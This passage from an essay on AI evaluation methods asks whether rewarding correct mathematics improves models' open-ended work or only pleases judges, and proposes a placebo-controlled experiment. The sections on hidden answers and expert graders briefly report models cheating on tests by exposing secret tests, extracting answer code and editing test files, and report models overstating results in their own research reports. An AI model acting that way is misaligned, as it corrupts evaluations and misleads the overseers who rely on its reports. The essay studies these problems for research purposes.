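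However, four passing changes are far too few to establish this. If a is the true share of test-passing changes that a project would accept, the chance that none of the four would be accepted is (1 − a)⁴, which stays above 5% until a reaches about 53%. METR also cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

The two projects have stricter standards than most software projects, and METR did little to tune the agent. Its reviewers also knew that an agent had written every change. In a March 2026 note, METR similarly reported that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted.

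A verdict of acceptable or unacceptable can also hide progress. An agent whose changes each needed two hours of repair would score zero, and so would a later agent whose changes each needed 15 minutes. METR also estimated repair times, which averaged 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. The estimates were rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code, but repair times can show improvement long before any change is good enough to accept.

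### METR's open-ended tasks of November 2026

METR is best known for its time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists automatic scoring among the systematic differences between its tasks and real ones.

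By early 2026, evaluators were also running out of tasks that the strongest models could fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks could narrow that interval, but Lee also raises the deeper problem that people may disagree about whether a piece of real work was done well, even after it is finished.

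METR addressed both problems in an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities models need for AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes much longer tasks and two that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

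Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgment because the graders are the people who would use it. According to the summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the bar may be lower than what the staff would find useful, or the findings may concern different models.

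Both findings can be true, and together they show why a count of useful designs is a poor measure of change. As with the code, a model could improve for a year while the count stayed at zero. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

### Scoring arguments against a person's ratings

The philosophy task resembles the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. (Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation.) In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of 951 critiques. The subjects include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

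Someone who uses the dataset shows a model a position and a critique, asks it to rate the critique, and compares its ratings with the human ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the scoring rule. All ratings run from 0 to 1, Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the reference rater's, and a lower loss is better. If the reference rater found the critique reasonably clear (0.5 or more),

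loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and strength is how well the critique attacks that point. Dead weight is material unrelated to the criticism, and the last term measures whether the critique sticks to one issue. For an unclear critique, only the overall rating and clarity count, each with half the weight.

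For example, a critique might attack the central claim with a weak argument. The reference rater gives it 0.9 for centrality, 0.2 for strength, 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 overall. A model that wrongly rates the argument as convincing also gives 0.9 for centrality, but gives 0.8 for strength, 0.9 for correctness and 0.7 overall. If the other ratings match, the model's loss is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.348.

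The model can't see the reference ratings, so it can't raise its score by writing persuasively. But the ratings are still a person's opinion, and a model that disagrees with the rater about a philosophical argument may be right. This task belongs with those on the earlier checkability scale that only expert agreement can settle, even though a program calculates the score.

The loss can also fall just because the model gives lower ratings. If the rater gives two critiques of the same position overall ratings of 0.2 and 0.4, and a model gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the model's average error is 0.25. If training only lowers both of the model's ratings by 0.2, to 0.4 and 0.3, the error drops to 0.15, but the model still rates the worse critique higher. Cooper and colleagues provide a second scoring rule, based on ranking pairs of critiques, that is better suited to catching this.

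The dataset can already be used to compare models before and after training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes giving base and trained models the same rating instructions and comparing their losses on 747 critiques. That training was meant to change the models' attitude to risk, so the results don't bear on mathematics, but a researcher could apply the same procedure to copies trained with a verifier. A lower loss after such training would be evidence that the model judges arguments better, but not necessarily that it writes better ones.

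### Hand grading of Epoch AI's own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

These two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but they were 17 points apart on open-ended work. This gap suggests that scores on such benchmarks don't fully determine how well a model does open-ended work.

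The models also fell short in ways that an answer key seldom measures. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They did better at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an LLM judge might have missed much of what the human graders noticed.

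The 17-point gap may not hold for other kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks, made with help from 14 specialist data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. The two evaluations cover different jobs, and either ranking could also reflect its graders' preferences.

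In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Astra does worse with human graders because it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This would produce strong benchmark scores and disappointing work. He formed this impression from using the model and reading other users' reactions, and Hong's scores are also consistent with simpler explanations, such as less practice at this kind of work.

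### Where expert graders go wrong

Human grading replaces the errors of an LLM judge with those of people. Experts disagree, even about work in their own field, and their disagreements make real differences look smaller. If one model's output is truly better in a share w of pairs, and an expert recognizes the better output with probability c, the expert prefers that model's output in a share

w′ = w × c + (1 − w) × (1 − c)

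of the pairs. With w = 60% and c = 75%, w′ is only 55%. To distinguish 60% from an even split at the 95% level takes about 96 pairs. To distinguish 55% takes about 384, four times as many, and someone has to pay experts to read all of them.

As with a panel of LLM judges, averaging several experts' grades doesn't remove a preference they share, such as a fondness for their profession's jargon. If mathematics training made a model's legal memos sound more like a law firm's, a panel of lawyers might overrate them.

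Experts also get tired. A grader who reads forty research plans in a day may check the first few carefully and skim the last. If all the plans from one model come at the end, fatigue will look like a difference between models, so careful researchers shuffle the plans.

Knowing that a machine wrote something can also change how people grade it. METR's reviewers saw no human changes alongside the agent's, so we can't tell whether they were harsher than they would have been on a colleague's code. This matters less when measuring transfer, because machines write both sets of answers and the grader need not know which copy wrote which. A grader who has read enough of a copy's output could still recognize it from a change in style.

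Persuasion is harder to deal with, because hiding the author's identity doesn't prevent it. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, the people a model misled were judging single answers. Agents have since begun to run whole research projects and report on them, and an expert who receives only the report must take much more on trust. In an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, models' reports on their own research overstated the results. An expert who graded the reports alone would probably have overrated the work, but Epoch AI had a result to compare the work with.

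### A result the model has not seen

That study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed. The models had never seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The outcome is easiest to express as a share of the human gain:

share = (result with the model's method − starting result) / (result with the human method − starting result)

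GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, these shares would correspond to scores of 51.5 and 50.2.

The task is open-ended in that a model could try many different methods. The score depends on how well the model's method works, so an original method that worked as well as the human researchers' would earn full credit, and a confident report would not raise the score.

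Anthropic's test of research judgment, described earlier, uses a withheld result in a weaker way. The Claude judge was better informed because it knew how each session had turned out, but the verdict still depended on its judgment, and nobody ran the steps the models had suggested.

A withheld result is also useful for only a short time. Two newer models in the Epoch AI study already had information about the human method. They did better than the first two but still didn't fully solve the task, and it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that information. Once a method is public, researchers need another unpublished or very recent one to test later models.

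One training method is a single test item, like one question on an exam, and it takes many items to measure a small difference between models. A model may have done badly because it is poor at inventing methods or because it chose an unlucky direction on this problem. The scores of 15% and 2% are both far below 100%, so the conclusion that neither model matched the researchers on this problem is secure, but the ranking of the two models is much less certain.

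### Forecasts that resolve

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, whose answers are unknown when the models submit their forecasts. Expert forecasters beat the best language model on a subset of 200 questions. This 2024 result doesn't show how current models would do.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

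Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of questions, p is the probability that the model gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Under this rule, a model does best by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is q and answers p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. Overstating its certainty worsens a model's expected score, whereas it might impress a judge.

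The disadvantage is that outcomes are noisy. Imagine two copies of a model and a set of independent events that each have a true probability of 70%. One copy always forecasts 70%, and the other always forecasts 60%. The better copy's average advantage is only 0.01. On a single question, however, it does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, which gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.092. The researcher would need around 320 resolved questions for an advantage of 0.01 to reach significance:

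N = (1.96 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 325

If many questions depend on the same election or oil price, they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would, so the researcher needs even more questions.

Waiting for answers is less of an obstacle in a study of transfer than in a test of the newest models. A researcher can take a small model that anyone can download and ask it about events that have happened since its developer finished training it. Any later training data must contain nothing about those events. The two copies must also work without a search engine, or with the same archive of old news. Otherwise a copy could look up the outcome or repeat the price from a prediction market, where people bet on the event.

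Even a perfect forecasting test would measure only part of good judgment. A shopkeeper who asks whether to take a loan wants an estimate of next year's sales, but also needs someone to notice that a smaller loan would be enough. A model could get better at forecasting sales without getting better at noticing such alternatives.

### Planted errors and other people's decisions

A researcher can also create a hidden answer by inserting one mistake into a good argument or research plan and then asking the model for criticism. The mistake might be a control group that differs from the treated group in an obvious way. The model can criticize any part of the work, but the researcher knows of at least one mistake it should find.

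The test also needs undamaged versions of the texts, because a model that objects to everything will find every planted error. One score is the share of damaged texts in which the model points out the flaw, minus the share of undamaged texts in which it makes the same complaint. If training raises the share of flaws found from 50% to 70% and the share of false complaints from 10% to 40%, the model finds more errors, but its score falls from 40 to 30 points because false complaints rose more than correct ones.

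Planted errors introduce a bias because they tend to be small enough to insert in a sentence or two, while real plans often fail because of something missing, such as a cheaper experiment that nobody considered. The original text may also have faults the researcher didn't know about, so an apparent false alarm can be a valid criticism.

Answers can also come from decisions by people outside the study, such as whether the maintainers of a software project accept or reject a change. Maintainers have to look after the code they accept, which gives them a reason to be careful that a paid grader may not have. But their decisions are only indirect evidence of quality, because they also turn down good changes when they are busy or don't want the feature, and they may treat a contribution differently if they know that an AI wrote it.

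### When the model finds the answer

A withheld answer is useful only if the model can't find it. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original human solution on the public website that hosted the project. METR excluded those runs and manually checked all other runs on the same tasks.

Newer models look for hidden answers more actively. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR reported that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating.

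How the evaluator counts cheating can change a model's success rate substantially. For example, a model might succeed honestly in 50 of 100 attempts, cheat successfully in 20 and fail in 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the evaluator leaves out the 20 attempts with cheating.

Cheating could distort a measurement of transfer, because training with a verifier can teach a model to cheat, as it did with the two Redwood Research models that edited their test files. If the trained copy searches for hidden answers and the control copy doesn't, an automatic score will count the cheating as better work. Forecasts are safer, at least until the event happens, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

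### Are these tasks checkable after all?

A skeptic can object that all the tasks with hidden answers are still checkable. A program can run the new training method and measure the result, calculate a Brier score, or match a criticism with a planted error. On this view, such tests measure how well reasoning carries over from one kind of checkable task to another, and essays and advice remain untested.

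The objection is partly right. A task is open-ended in practice when a person has to choose among many approaches without knowing which will turn out well. Someone inventing a training method faces that difficulty even though the final result is a number. So if a model got better at inventing methods after training only on mathematics, that would be much stronger evidence of broad transfer than if it got better at answering physics questions. It would still be little evidence of transfer to writing short stories, which have no later outcome to check.

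Developers can also train models on these same tasks, by rewarding accurate forecasts of events whose outcomes are already known or experiments that improve a measured result. Any later gain on similar tests would then come from direct training.

The larger difficulty is that tasks with outcomes are an unrepresentative sample of open-ended work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks toward cut-and-dried tasks, so they overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. Even within one company, a test's result can depend heavily on which tasks it includes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for running models efficiently.

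The same unevenness can distort a gain. In this invented example, a research job has three parts, and training on mathematics improves each by a different amount:

| Part of the job | Gain from mathematics training (points) | Share of the real job | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| Running experiments | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Writing up the findings | 5 | 20% | 10% |

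The average gain across the real job is 5 points, but the test shows 8.5 because most of its tasks come from the part that is easiest to score. If researchers knew the gain for each part, they could correct the average by weighting each part by its share of the job, but this wouldn't work for a part that the test leaves out.

The error would usually make transfer look larger than it is, because the parts of a job that are easy to score tend to resemble the tasks the model trained on. Experts can grade every part of the job, including the choice of what to study, but persuasive writing and fashion can sway them. If a gain appears in both the expert grades and the scores against hidden answers, a persuasive style or a convenient choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it alone. If it appears only in the scores against hidden answers, the improvement may be confined to work with measurable results.

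### Why the results so far are not measurements of transfer

All these evaluations tested finished models with undisclosed training, so they measure performance but not whether reasoning carries over from other tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 may have scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's work because its reasoning carries over better, or because Anthropic trained it on more work of that kind. The low scores are just as ambiguous, because a model that achieves 2% of a human method's gain might have achieved nothing without its training on mathematics and code.

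Progress over time doesn't resolve this. OpenAI's estimate for research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and its estimate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These large gains in real work count against the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks, but some of the rise may come from direct training on the same kinds of research task.

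## An evaluation design that could tell transfer from judge-pleasing

No study described so far has enough controls to show whether rewarding correct mathematics improves a model's open-ended work or only changes it in ways that graders like. This section proposes a design that combines methods researchers already use separately. Researchers would train several groups of copies of one base model and compare the copies' work in five ways. Each group is called an arm, as in a clinical trial.

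### Control groups in brain-training research

Psychologists faced a similar problem when companies began selling computer games that supposedly improved memory and attention in daily life. In 2014, more than 70 scientists signed a public letter saying that no compelling evidence supported these claims. Another 133 scientists and practitioners replied that there was plenty of such evidence.

*Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the studies that brain-training companies and their supporters cited. The review found extensive evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies met all of the review's standards for a good experiment.

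Several of those standards concern the control group. People tend to do better the second time they take a test, so researchers need to compare the trained group with people who also took it twice. A passive control group only takes the tests. An active control group also spends the training hours on another activity, which helps to account for effort, motivation and contact with the experimenters. That activity has to match the real training closely, and ideally differs only in the ingredient that supposedly produces the benefit.

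In RLVR, that ingredient is the link between reward and correctness. The untrained base model is therefore a passive control for the trained model. Au, Gibson and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions* that researchers disagree about whether active controls change the results of brain-training studies. For language models, the choice of control can matter a great deal, as the gains from random rewards showed.

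People also know which training they received and may do better because they expect to, so Simons and colleagues recommend measuring expectations in both groups. In a study of language models, the graders' expectations are the bigger concern, and hiding from graders which arm each output came from addresses most of it.

### The training arms

The proposed experiment has five arms, all starting from the same base model.

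| Arm | Training prompts | What earns a reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | Mathematics problems | A right answer | The training under study |
| Shuffled rewards | The same problems | Chance | Placebo |
| Format rewards | The same problems | Any answer in the required format | Placebo that teaches the model to finish and format its answers |
| Reward model | Chat prompts | A high score from the reward model | A known source of judge-pleasing outputs |
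| No training | None | – | Passive control |

Shuffling the verifier's marks gives a better-matched placebo than a coin toss, which would be simplest but might reward more or fewer attempts than the verifier does. The verifier marks each group of 16 attempts as usual, and a program then randomly reassigns those marks within the group. If 4 of the 16 are right, 4 randomly chosen attempts get the reward. This removes the link to correctness without changing the average reward or the sizes of the advantages.

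Even a good placebo doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. Correct rewards can reinforce a style that merely accompanies right answers, such as numbered steps, while shuffled rewards don't favor it. The correct-reward copies could therefore look better to a judge because of their style, even if their reasoning is no better.

The reward-model arm tests whether the measurements can detect judge-pleasing. If they can't detect it in these copies, which are the most likely to show it, they can't rule it out in the copies trained on mathematics. Chat training may also bring real improvement, so some of the reward-model copies should continue training well past the point where experts stop seeing any benefit.

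The closest existing experiment, by Yin and colleagues, had no placebo arm, but its running times suggest how long this design would take. Each run on the 4-billion-parameter model took 2.6 to 3.4 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. At about 3 hours each, five runs of each of the four trained arms would take around 60 hours on such a machine.

### Five measurements

All the prompts should be private and newer than the base model's training data. On these prompts, researchers would take the following measurements:

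1. An LLM judge compares outputs from two arms, in both orders. The judge comes from a different model family than the base model and the reward model.
2. Experts compare a subsample of the same pairs without knowing which arm wrote which output.
3. The LLM judge compares the pairs again after another model has rewritten both outputs in the same style.
4. Each copy criticizes texts with planted errors, and undamaged versions of the same texts.
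5. Each copy answers questions with withheld answers, such as forecasts of events that happened after its training data ended.

The judge needs a test of its own before the experiment starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit changes only the presentation and must change it when an edit changes what matters. They measured both with edits to scientific claims, where the judge had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Let x be the original text and J(x) the judge's verdict on it. Then

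S = share of presentation edits for which J(edited x) = J(x)

R = share of substantive edits for which J(edited x) ≠ J(x)

A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so the two numbers have to be read together. The seven judges in the study averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. Their verdicts rarely changed with the format, but they also missed about two thirds of the changes that made a claim stronger or broader. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

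These results come from single claims, and a judge comparing whole essays may detect more. But they suggest that an unchanged judge score is weak evidence against transfer, because the judge might have missed the improvement.

The same study describes a way to plant errors. A model from one family writes the edit and a model from a second family checks it. Three people then decide whether the meaning changed, without knowing which version was edited. They confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 cases. Without the human check, about one in seven planted errors would not have been a real error, and a model that ignored it would have lost credit unfairly.

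### Rewriting every output in one style

Style-matched rewriting tests whether a judge still prefers one arm's outputs when both arms' outputs have the same style. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a suitable instruction that tells GPT-4o to change only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow while preserving every fact, number, argument and conclusion. GPT-4o rewrites each response separately. For a study of transfer, the instruction should also fix the layout, such as by requiring plain paragraphs without headings or bold text.

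If an arm's advantage disappears after rewriting, style probably produced it, but if the advantage survives, the content must differ in some way that raises the judge's scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) used this reasoning to investigate why judges misgrade students' mathematics. Students write less tidily than models, so the researchers rewrote 72 badly misgraded solutions in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy writing was not the main problem.

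Telling the judge to ignore style doesn't work well, though it would take less effort. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas and produced 15 versions of each, some with different wording and others with weaker or stronger content. Four general-purpose judges gave the version with stronger content a higher score only 50.4% of the time on average. Ties counted as failures, so this is not quite the same as guessing. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the figure to only 55.1%.

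### Separating a trait from the method used to measure it

The reason for using such different measurements comes from personality testing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait a psychologist wants to measure with a particular way of measuring it. Both affect the score, so a psychologist who measures only one trait by one method can't tell how much each contributes.

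Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and to put all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They illustrate it with invented data for three traits and three methods. These three correlations show how it works:

| What is compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait A by method 1, trait A by method 2 | 0.57 |
| Trait A by method 1, trait B by method 1 | 0.51 |
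| Trait A by method 1, trait B by method 2 | 0.22 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Measurements of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate.
- They should correlate more strongly than measurements that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

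The three correlations in the table meet the first three requirements, though the third only narrowly. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both and at 0.22 when the methods differ. Much of their apparent similarity therefore comes from sharing a method.

Real tests often did worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected classmates' general opinion of each child.

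An LLM judge could have a similarly general preference for one arm's outputs. To detect it, the test should include requests that need little reasoning, such as a birthday greeting, and requests that need a lot, such as advice about a loan. Better reasoning should improve the loan advice much more than the greeting. If the judge prefers the trained copy's greetings as strongly as its loan advice, the gain probably comes from style or more complete answers. This test uses the logic of the matrix but not its calculations, because Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people and this experiment compares gains across arms.

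Their paper also explains why a second LLM judge adds so little. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between very different methods shows validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that were highly consistent when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but severely biased by the order of the answers. An expert's preference and the score on a set of forecasts have much less in common than two judges' verdicts, so agreement between them is stronger evidence of validity.

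Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for evaluating them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports one for personality questionnaires. The study used human ratings as the main standard for checking the questionnaires against the models' behavior, and no LLM judge rated models from its own provider.

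Many benchmark papers still omit such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how the correct-reward copies should perform if only one explanation is true. A plus means they do better than the copies they are compared with, a minus means they do worse, and 0 means no difference. All rows except the last use new private prompts.

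| Measurement and comparison | Real transfer | Style shift | Judge-pleasing content | Contamination | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, against no training | + | + or − | + | 0 | + |
| LLM judge, against placebo | + | + or − | + | 0 | 0 |
| LLM judge after rewriting, against placebo | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Blind experts, against placebo | + | slight + or − | 0 or − | 0 | 0 |
| Planted errors, against placebo | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
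| Withheld answers, against placebo | + | 0 | 0 | + if the answers leaked | 0 |
| LLM judge on old public prompts, against no training | + | + or − | + | + | + |

Judge-pleasing content here means material that the judge overrates and that survives a rewrite, such as a false claim that the answer meets every requirement. A style shift can also please the judge, but rewriting removes its effect. The contamination column covers leaked test items. If the judge's preferences leaked instead, the results would look like a style shift or judge-pleasing content.

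No single measurement can separate all the explanations:

- Real transfer and elicitation both produce a plus in every comparison of LLM judge scores with the untrained model. Only a placebo arm can separate them.
- Real transfer and a style shift can both raise the judge's score against the placebo. Rewriting separates them.
- Real transfer and judge-pleasing content both survive rewriting, so separating them takes blind experts or planted errors.
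- Contamination and elicitation both raise scores on old public prompts, but only elicitation also raises them on new ones.

Two cases remain difficult to interpret. Mathematics training might improve how a model organizes advice without improving its forecasts or its ability to find errors. Expert preference would then be the only evidence that the change did more than please the judge. Correct rewards, unlike the placebo rewards, might also elicit an existing ability, such as careful planning that the base model shows only occasionally. This would count as transfer because rewarding right answers caused it, but the gain might stop growing once the model always planned carefully.

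### How many comparisons the experiment needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50% with 80% power at the usual 95% significance level, researchers need about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. For p = 0.55 this gives (1.398 / 0.05)² ≈ 780. The earlier figure of 384 comparisons is the number at which an observed win rate of 55% just reaches significance. A study of that size would miss a true win rate of 55% about half the time.

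Smaller differences take many more comparisons to detect. Detecting a win rate of 60% takes about 190 comparisons, and detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. If an expert needs 20 minutes per comparison, 780 comparisons take 260 hours. A subsample of 200 would take 67 hours, but it could reliably detect only win rates of about 60% or more.

Researchers also have to repeat the training. Comparing one copy from each arm 780 times gives a precise win rate for those two copies, but another pair trained the same way might have a different one. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error from 780 comparisons is 1.8 points, so the total standard error with a single pair is √(1.8² + 2²) ≈ 2.7 points. Spreading the same 780 comparisons over five pairs reduces the total to √(1.8² + 2²/5) ≈ 2.0 points.

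With many arms and measurements, some differences will look significant by chance. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Simons and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration, which means publishing the measurements and planned analysis before collecting data. They cite a review of large heart, lung and blood trials in the United States. Before 2000, 57% of the trials reported a benefit, compared with 8% afterwards, when new federal rules required preregistration. Other changes may have contributed, but the size of the drop suggests that flexible reporting had produced many of the earlier successes.

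Requiring a significant gain on every measurement would be too strict. If four independent measurements each have 80% power, a real improvement will be significant in all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The preregistered plan should therefore specify one main comparison, such as expert preference for the correct-reward copies over the shuffled-reward copies, and how the other results will affect its interpretation.

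### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run the experiment with five copies per trained arm. The LLM judge makes 800 comparisons for each entry in the table, and the experts make 400. The planted-error score (errors found minus false complaints) comes from 1,000 damaged texts and 1,000 undamaged ones. "Placebo" means the shuffled-reward arm. The numbers are invented, and the margins of error below leave out variation between copies.

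| Measurement | Correct rewards against no training | Correct rewards against placebo | Reward model against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, original outputs | 78% | 62% | 81% |
| LLM judge, rewritten outputs | 74% | 56% | 60% |
| Blind experts, original outputs | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| Planted errors, difference in score | +9 points | +6 points | +1 point |

A study with only an LLM judge and an untrained base model for comparison would have reported a 78% win rate. The win rate against the placebo, the copies trained with shuffled rewards, is 62%, so those copies must have gained part of the same advantage without learning which answers were right.

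Rewriting lowers the 62% to 56%, which suggests that part of the remaining advantage was style. The lower figure is still clearly above 50%, with a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. The experts also preferred the correct-reward copies 56% of the time, with a margin of 5 points. This result is only just significant, but it is supported by the planted errors, where the correct-reward copies scored 6 points higher, with a margin of about 5. They couldn't have gained those points by writing more attractively.

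The reward-model copies show that the measurements can detect an inflated score. Their win rate falls from 81% to 60% after rewriting, the experts prefer them only 57% of the time, and they hardly do better at finding errors.

The researchers then divide the rewritten outputs by type of request. The correct-reward copies beat the placebo copies 60% of the time on requests that need a lot of reasoning and 52% on requests that need little, which is the pattern better reasoning would produce. On 800 forecasts, though, the correct-reward copies' Brier score is better by only 0.001, with a margin of error of 0.006, so it is unclear whether their judgment about future events improved.

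Rewarding correct mathematics produced a small but real improvement in advice and criticism, much smaller than the original 78% suggested. The experiment doesn't show any transfer to forecasting.

The same 62% win rate could have had other explanations. If it had fallen to 51% after rewriting and the experts had been evenly split, the best explanation would have been a style shift. If it had fallen only to 61% after rewriting while the experts preferred the placebo copies, judge-pleasing content would have been more likely. A win rate of 78% against no training but 50% against the placebo would have suggested elicitation.

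### Objections to the design

Rewriting may remove substance as well as style. In the study of research ideas, two annotators checked rewrites that were meant to change only the style. They found that the content was kept in 97.5% of simple paraphrases, 95% of plain versions and 87.5% of versions full of hype. It is therefore better to rewrite into a plain style than an elaborate one.

Rewriting can add content too. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen claims without changing their meaning, it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67.4% of the 46 cases in the first batch, most readers thought the meaning had changed. Better instructions did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

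If the rewriting model damages both arms' outputs equally, a real difference becomes harder to see, but neither arm gains an advantage. Unequal changes are worse because they can favor one arm. For example, the model might repair a confused argument from a placebo copy while leaving a sound argument from a correct-reward copy unchanged, which would hide real transfer. Researchers can check for this by inserting known errors into some outputs before rewriting and counting how many survive.

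Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial solution for measuring how much a judge or reward model values a feature such as headings. Removing the headings with a single rewrite may also correct typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the two effects. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to put the headings back:

effect of headings = score(headings removed, then restored) − score(headings removed)

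Both versions have now been through the rewriting model, so the typo corrections cancel out. This works if the unintended changes don't depend on whether the model is adding or removing headings, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the headings. For the same reason, researchers should never compare a rewritten output from one arm with an original output from another.

Another problem is that rewriting removes good organization, which can help a reader, along with useless decoration. The experts in the proposed experiment therefore read the original outputs.

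Experts are expensive, but researchers could save money by using fewer kinds of task and collecting enough expert comparisons on each. This is better than hiring experts only if the LLM judge finds a difference that survives rewriting. Judges miss many changes in substance, so that approach would sometimes end an experiment that experts would have found worthwhile.

Only developers can run the training arms at the scale of the leading models. University researchers can run the experiment on small models of several sizes and see whether the gain over the placebo grows with model size or training length. That would give some indication of what happens in larger models, though the trend might not continue.

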